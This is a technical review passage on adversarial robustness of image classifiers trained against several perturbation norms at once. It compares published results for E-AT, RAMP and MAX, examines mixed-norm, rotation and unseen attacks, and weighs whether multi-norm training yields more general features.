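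On ImageNet, the hardest norm was L1 rather than L-infinity. The best ResNet-50 result, 23.1%, came from a network first trained against L2, which already had 14.0% accuracy under L1. The best starting point and the norm that most limits accuracy on the union therefore depend on the dataset and the budgets.

Jiang and Singh report 29.1% for RAMP on XCiT-S and 20.9% on the ResNet-50. In their own tests, E-AT reached 23.4% and 17.8% on the same networks, 5.7 and 3.1 points lower. But their E-AT figures are more than three points below Croce and Hein's for the same method, networks and budgets. Most of the difference for the ResNet-50 is under L1, where Croce and Hein measured 24.0% and Jiang and Singh 18.8%. The two methods can therefore be compared fairly only within one paper. Across the two papers, E-AT would appear to beat RAMP on the ResNet-50, by 21.7% to 20.9%.

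Yan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs instead of one. The best union accuracy on 2,000 validation images was 20.2% with SGD, 16.2% with Muon and 2.5% with AdamW. By the end of training, accuracy with SGD had fallen to 7.8%. They tried few settings because the runs took so much compute, and the paper misprints the budgets, listing the same L2 value for both the L-infinity and L1 attacks. The results still suggest that long multi-norm training on ImageNet is hard to keep stable, and that a single epoch of fine-tuning does about as well.

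None of these accuracies is a certified bound. An earlier method by Croce and Hein uses the geometry of the L1 and L-infinity balls during training to prove robustness for every norm with $p \ge 1$, but it works only for small networks and relatively small perturbation budgets. Fine-tuning raised certified union robustness in the 2024 study of certified multi-norm training, as it did for robustness against attacks in E-AT.

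Yan and colleagues also prove a bound for the union of the three norms. It multiplies the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input, and replaces each norm's ball of allowed perturbations with an L2 ball large enough to contain it. For L1, this means protecting against every L2 perturbation up to size 12, which is 24 times the usual L2 budget. They describe the result behind the bound as a structural property of Muon's updates, not a tight certificate, and the bound is far too loose to certify the CIFAR-10 accuracies in their tables.

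## Whether multi-norm robustness extends to other attacks

The best ResNet-18 models trained against several norms classify 40 to 45% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly when the attacker may choose among L1, L2 and L-infinity. Each of these attacks stays inside one of the three norm balls. An attacker could also combine two norms, use a norm or budget the model wasn't trained on, rotate, recolour or blur the image, or cover part of it with a patch. Changes like these can look minor to a person but be large in every pixel norm. For example, if an image consists of black and white vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes every pixel value by 1, the largest change possible.

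Models trained against several norms perform well when the attacker splits a single budget between two of those norms. On attacks less like those used in training, their advantage over models trained against one norm is small and uneven.

### Mixing the trained norms

Tramèr and Boneh define an affine attacker, who divides one budget between two types of perturbation. For L-infinity and L1, the attacker picks a fraction $\beta$ and adds together a perturbation with an L-infinity norm of up to $\beta\epsilon_\infty$ and one with an L1 norm of up to $(1-\beta)\epsilon_1$. With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets and $\beta = 0.5$, the attacker can change every value by up to 4/255 and use a further L1 budget of 6 for a few large changes.

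Against a linear classifier, this gains the attacker nothing. The two parts together lower the margin by at most

$$\beta\,\big(\epsilon_\infty\|w\|_1\big) + (1-\beta)\,\big(\epsilon_1\|w\|_\infty\big),$$

which is a weighted average of the damage each attack could do with its full budget. If L-infinity alone can lower the margin by 5 and L1 alone by 3, an even split lowers it by 4. A linear classifier that withstands both attacks therefore withstands every mixture, and so does a network that is linear across both balls.

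Together, these mixtures form the convex hull of the two balls, which at the usual budgets contains every L2 perturbation of size up to about 0.61. The L2 results for E-AT, which never trains on L2 attacks, therefore already measure its robustness to some of these mixtures.

A non-linear classifier has no such guarantee. In the toy task with one strong feature and many weak ones, a classifier that caps the influence of the strong feature reached about 67% union accuracy, with an L1 budget of 3 and an L-infinity budget of $1.5\eta$. An affine attacker can combine a third of the L1 budget with two thirds of the L-infinity budget, giving perturbations of size 1 and $\eta$. These are exactly large enough to set the strong feature and the mean of every weak feature to zero. Nothing in the input then depends on the label, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

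The CIFAR-10 network that Tramèr and Boneh trained on both norms behaved much more like the linear case. Their attack updated the L1 and L-infinity parts in turn, and accuracy fell from 61.1% against the union to 58.0% against mixtures. They count this as no real gain for the attacker, but the drop is 31 images out of 1,000, so the network isn't perfectly linear. They left out the same test for their MNIST models because those models mask their gradients.

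Mixing norms is much more damaging when the attacker doesn't have to split the budget. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Perturbation Attack*, let the attacker choose a norm separately for each input value. Each iteration of the attack

1. computes the usual L1, L2 and L-infinity steps from the same gradient
2. assigns each value to one of the three steps, using a short inner optimisation to find the assignment that raises the loss most
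3. projects the values assigned to each norm onto that norm's ball, with the full budget for that norm.

Such a perturbation can move 24 values by 0.5, using the full L1 budget of 12, and also move the other 3,048 values by 0.03. An affine attacker could make only one of these changes in full. Against a linear classifier, the total damage is nearly the sum of the damage from the two parts, rather than their average.

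A CIFAR-10 model trained with MSD kept 44.1% accuracy under the strongest single-norm attack but only 26.0% under Tran and colleagues' attack. Its perturbations weren't larger overall. Judging by the signal-to-noise ratios they report, the successful perturbations had a typical L2 norm of roughly 1.3, compared with 1.6 for AutoAttack under L-infinity, partly because their attack stops as soon as the label changes.

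The mixed attack evidently missed many of the worst perturbations. It left three models trained only against L-infinity with about 21% accuracy, five points below the MSD model's 26.0%, but AutoAttack under L1 cut the same three to between 7.1% and 10.7%. The mixed attack could have used any of those L1 perturbations by assigning every value to L1, so the three models' true accuracy against mixtures is at most 10.7%. The MSD model's may also be well below 26.0%. Multi-norm training probably does help here, but these results can't establish by how much, especially as the models also differ in architecture and training data.

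### Rotation and translation

Tramèr and Boneh also tested an attacker who rotates the picture by up to 30 degrees and shifts it by up to three pixels in each direction. On CIFAR-10, L-infinity training raised accuracy under this attack only from 5.9% to about 9%. A model trained on rotations and shifts reached about 83%, but had 0.0% accuracy under L-infinity attacks. Training on both attacks with the MAX method gave a union accuracy of 65.7%, about five points below the 71.0% possible without a trade-off. On MNIST, the same method gave 83.8%, compared with about 91% possible without a trade-off.

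The pattern is the same as between L1 and L-infinity, and Tramèr and Boneh explain it with a version of their trade-off theorem for rotations. They place the features of the toy task on a grid and let the strong feature vary a little around the label instead of taking only two values. All the weak features have the same distribution, so a small rotation or shift matters only because it moves the strong feature to one of $N$ places. Shifts of up to three pixels give $7 \times 7 = 49$ places.

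The difficult part is to show that moving a feature can have the same effect as reversing its sign:

1. The attacker swaps the strong feature with the value at a random one of the $N$ places. One unusual value among $N$ noisy ones is hard to find, so the result looks almost like an input with only weak features. The remaining statistical difference shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.
2. Hiding a strong feature of the opposite sign gives almost the same result.
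3. The attacker can therefore hide the real strong feature and then run the second swap in reverse. The input now looks as if its strong feature had pointed to the other class from the start.

The rest of the argument is the same as for L1 and L-infinity, and it shows that any classifier's average error over the two attacks is at least one half minus a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. With 49 places and at least 200 weak features, two separate classifiers can each keep their error below 10% against one of the attacks, but Tramèr and Boneh estimate numerically that any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%.

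Mixing helps the attacker far more here than it does with two norms. Half of an L_p budget does half the damage to a linear classifier, but a small part of a rotation budget can do as much damage as all of it. Suppose a linear classifier has a margin of 1.1 on some input. The full L-infinity attack can lower the margin by 1, and so can moving the strong feature to the worst of the 49 places, so neither attack succeeds alone. If the worst place is right next to the feature's original position, the move needs only 2/49 of the rotation budget, which leaves about 96% of the L-infinity budget. Together they lower the margin by 1.96, so the combined attack succeeds. Tramèr and Boneh prove that such inputs exist for every linear classifier in this task that gives all features positive weight and the strong one the most.

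The networks showed the same weakness to mixed attacks. Tramèr and Boneh scaled random rotations and shifts by $\beta$, ran an L-infinity attack with the remaining budget on each transformed image, and kept the worst result. Accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST, although both models had been trained on both attacks.

A model can also resist rotations without learning anything about rotated objects. On CIFAR-10, rotating or shifting a picture leaves black pixels at its edges. Tramèr and Boneh note that a simple rule could send pictures with such pixels to a model trained only on rotations and shifts, and all others to a model trained only on L-infinity attacks. This would match the best possible average accuracy, about 77%. The model they trained on both attacks with AVG reached 73.0%, so it had not learned this shortcut.

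### Attacks and corruptions outside the training set

Jiang and Singh compared multi-norm and single-norm CIFAR-10 models on six attacks that none of the models had trained on. The L0 attack changes up to nine pixels and uses no gradients. The others add fog, snow or Gabor noise (a striped texture), warp the picture slightly, or alter its JPEG-compressed form. In all six, the attacker optimises the change to fool the model. Jiang and Singh also measured accuracy under common corruptions, such as random noise and blur, which aren't aimed at any model. The table gives percent accuracy for WRN-28-10 networks, with the average and union taken over the six attacks.

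| Test | L1 only | L2 only | L-infinity only | E-AT | MAX | RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common corruptions | 78.2 | 77.2 | 73.4 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 75.5 |
| L0 | 79.0 | 67.5 | 55.5 | 58.5 | 56.2 | 55.5 |
| Fog | 41.4 | 48.7 | 44.7 | 35.9 | 42.9 | 40.5 |
| Snow | 22.9 | 26.1 | 32.9 | 35.3 | 35.4 | 40.2 |
| Gabor | 40.5 | 44.1 | 53.8 | 50.7 | 49.8 | 52.9 |
| Warp | 48.9 | 53.2 | 56.6 | 55.7 | 57.8 | 60.3 |
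| JPEG | 48.4 | 45.4 | 33.4 | 60.3 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| Average | 46.9 | 47.5 | 46.2 | 49.4 | 49.6 | 50.9 |
| Union | 12.8 | 16.2 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 24.4 | 26.1 |

All three multi-norm models have a higher union accuracy than the best single-norm model, by 2.8 to 7.0 points. They also have a higher average accuracy, but most of that lead comes from the JPEG attack. Without it, only RAMP has a higher average than the L-infinity model, at 49.9% compared with 48.7%, while MAX averages 48.4% and E-AT 47.2%. The JPEG attack probably affects the union accuracy as well, since JPEG and snow reduce the L-infinity model's accuracy the most.

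All three multi-norm models score lower than the L-infinity model under fog and Gabor noise. Under L0 attacks, they score barely higher than the L-infinity model and more than 20 points lower than the L1 model, even though they trained on L1 perturbations and L1 is the norm closest to L0.

The L0 result may not mean much, however. Jiang and Singh also tested a model designed for natural corruptions, which had 0.0% accuracy under the JPEG attack but kept 74.1% under L0, so an attack limited to nine pixels and 5,000 queries may be weak. The ranking also changed on a ResNet-18, where MAX kept 70.8% under L0 and E-AT kept 58.5%. These tests had no single-norm baseline, so they can't show whether training on several norms helped.

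Multi-norm training also shows no advantage on common corruptions. Among the adversarially trained models, the L1 and L2 models do best, and E-AT and MAX do worst. This ranking roughly follows clean accuracy. Among the ResNet-18s trained from scratch in the previous section, the single-norm models had 84 to 89% clean accuracy, compared with about 80 to 82% for E-AT, MAX and RAMP. Accuracy on random corruptions is also a poor guide to adversarial robustness. The corruption specialist scored 91.1% on random corruptions but 0.0% on the union of the six attacks.

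In Jiang and Singh's experiments, multi-norm training made the worst case over these six attacks somewhat less bad, with each attack tested at only one strength. This supports a weaker claim than their description of multi-norm robustness as the key to generalising to other threat models.

MultiRobustBench, a larger benchmark from Dai and colleagues, tested 16 models on nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. According to Talluri's summary, worst-case accuracy was below random guessing, even where average accuracy had improved. The worst case depends heavily on the strongest settings in the test, and a strong enough attack can push any model's accuracy to zero, so the result is less bad than it sounds. It also covers defended models in general, so it is not evidence for or against multi-norm training in particular.

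### Training on more kinds of attack

If robustness doesn't carry over to new attacks, a defender can train on those attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* did this with 21 attacks: L1, L2 and L-infinity, one attack guided by a model of human perception, and 17 others, including blur, fog, kaleidoscope patterns and colour shifts. Ten epochs of fine-tuning raised an L-infinity-trained ResNet-18's average accuracy on the 18 attacks outside the L_p norms from 35.9% to between 48.5% and 50.7%, depending on the method, without reducing clean accuracy. Because the model had trained on all of these attacks, the gain isn't evidence that robustness extends to unseen ones.

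In a more informative follow-up experiment, the researchers always trained on the three L_p attacks and added the other 18 in six groups of three, one group at a time. Adding the glitch, kaleidoscope and blur attacks clearly improved robustness to those three, and adding the prison-bar, whirlpool and polka-dot attacks did the same for that group. Robustness to snow, Gabor noise and JPEG attacks hardly changed when other groups were added. Adding edge, fog and texture attacks slightly reduced robustness to two other groups, and L_p robustness declined a little as more attacks were added. A model therefore mostly had to train on an attack to become more robust to it.

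### Training on a perceptual distance

A defender can also replace the list of attacks with a single broader limit. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw and colleagues train models against any perturbation within a small LPIPS distance of the original image. LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look, and perturbations within this limit can include slight warps and colour shifts as well as faint noise. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they report more than twice the accuracy of the next best model against the union of five attacks, without training on any of the five.

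The model was not trained on these attacks, but many of their perturbations may have been inside the LPIPS ball. The result is good evidence that a perceptual ball includes more of the perturbations worth training against than a pixel-norm ball does, but weaker evidence that the model is robust to perturbations outside the LPIPS ball.

The main objection to training with LPIPS is that an attacker can fool the metric, as earlier attacks on such metrics showed. An attacker could look for a change that people hardly notice but that LPIPS scores as large, so it would fall outside the set of changes the model trained on. If LPIPS instead gives a low score to a change that turns one object into another, the model learns to keep a label that is no longer correct. Pixel norms also make both kinds of error.

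### Better features or a larger covered set

Multi-norm models do somewhat better on unseen attacks, and there are two possible explanations. Training on very different perturbations might force a network to use more general features, because few image patterns survive all of them. Or the training might only enlarge the set of perturbations the network resists, so that an unseen attack fails when it falls inside or near that set.

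If multi-norm training produced more general features, it should improve robustness to unrelated attacks. RAMP comes closest, beating every single-norm model on snow and warping as well as JPEG. But E-AT, trained on the same two norms (L1 and L-infinity), reached only 35.3% under snow, compared with 40.2% for RAMP. Much of RAMP's advantage under snow must therefore come from something other than the choice of norms, possibly its use of clean images during training.

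L_p training also improves robustness to most of the non-L_p attacks in the bandit study, which suggests that some of what a network learns applies beyond the L_p ball. But that experiment trained on one attack at a time, so it doesn't show whether training on several norms transfers better than training on one.

The rest of the evidence is explained more naturally by training that covers a larger set of perturbations than by better features. Models trained on L1 and L-infinity attacks resist L2 attacks inside the convex hull of the two balls. Their gains on unseen attacks are mostly on JPEG, with little or nothing on fog and Gabor noise. L-infinity training adds about three points against rotations. When researchers added new groups of attacks to training, the clear improvements were on the groups just added. These results don't rule out better features, but so far better features aren't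 needed to explain them.

The comparison that would best separate the two explanations is between accuracy gains and distance from the training set. For a perturbation $\delta$, how far it lies outside the hull of the L1 and L-infinity balls is

$$D(\delta) = \min_{a+b=\delta}\left(\frac{\|a\|_1}{\epsilon_1} + \frac{\|b\|_\infty}{\epsilon_\infty}\right),$$

which is at most 1 for anything an affine attacker could produce. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, brightening a whole picture by 0.1 gives a value of about 3.2, and changing every value in a patch of 5 by 5 pixels by 0.5 gives about 3.1. Researchers could compute $D$ for the successful fog, snow and JPEG perturbations, then compare single-norm and multi-norm networks with the same architecture and similar clean accuracy. If the multi-norm advantage disappears as $D$ rises above 1, a larger covered set is enough to explain it. An advantage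 that persists at values of 3 or more would be much better evidence for general features.
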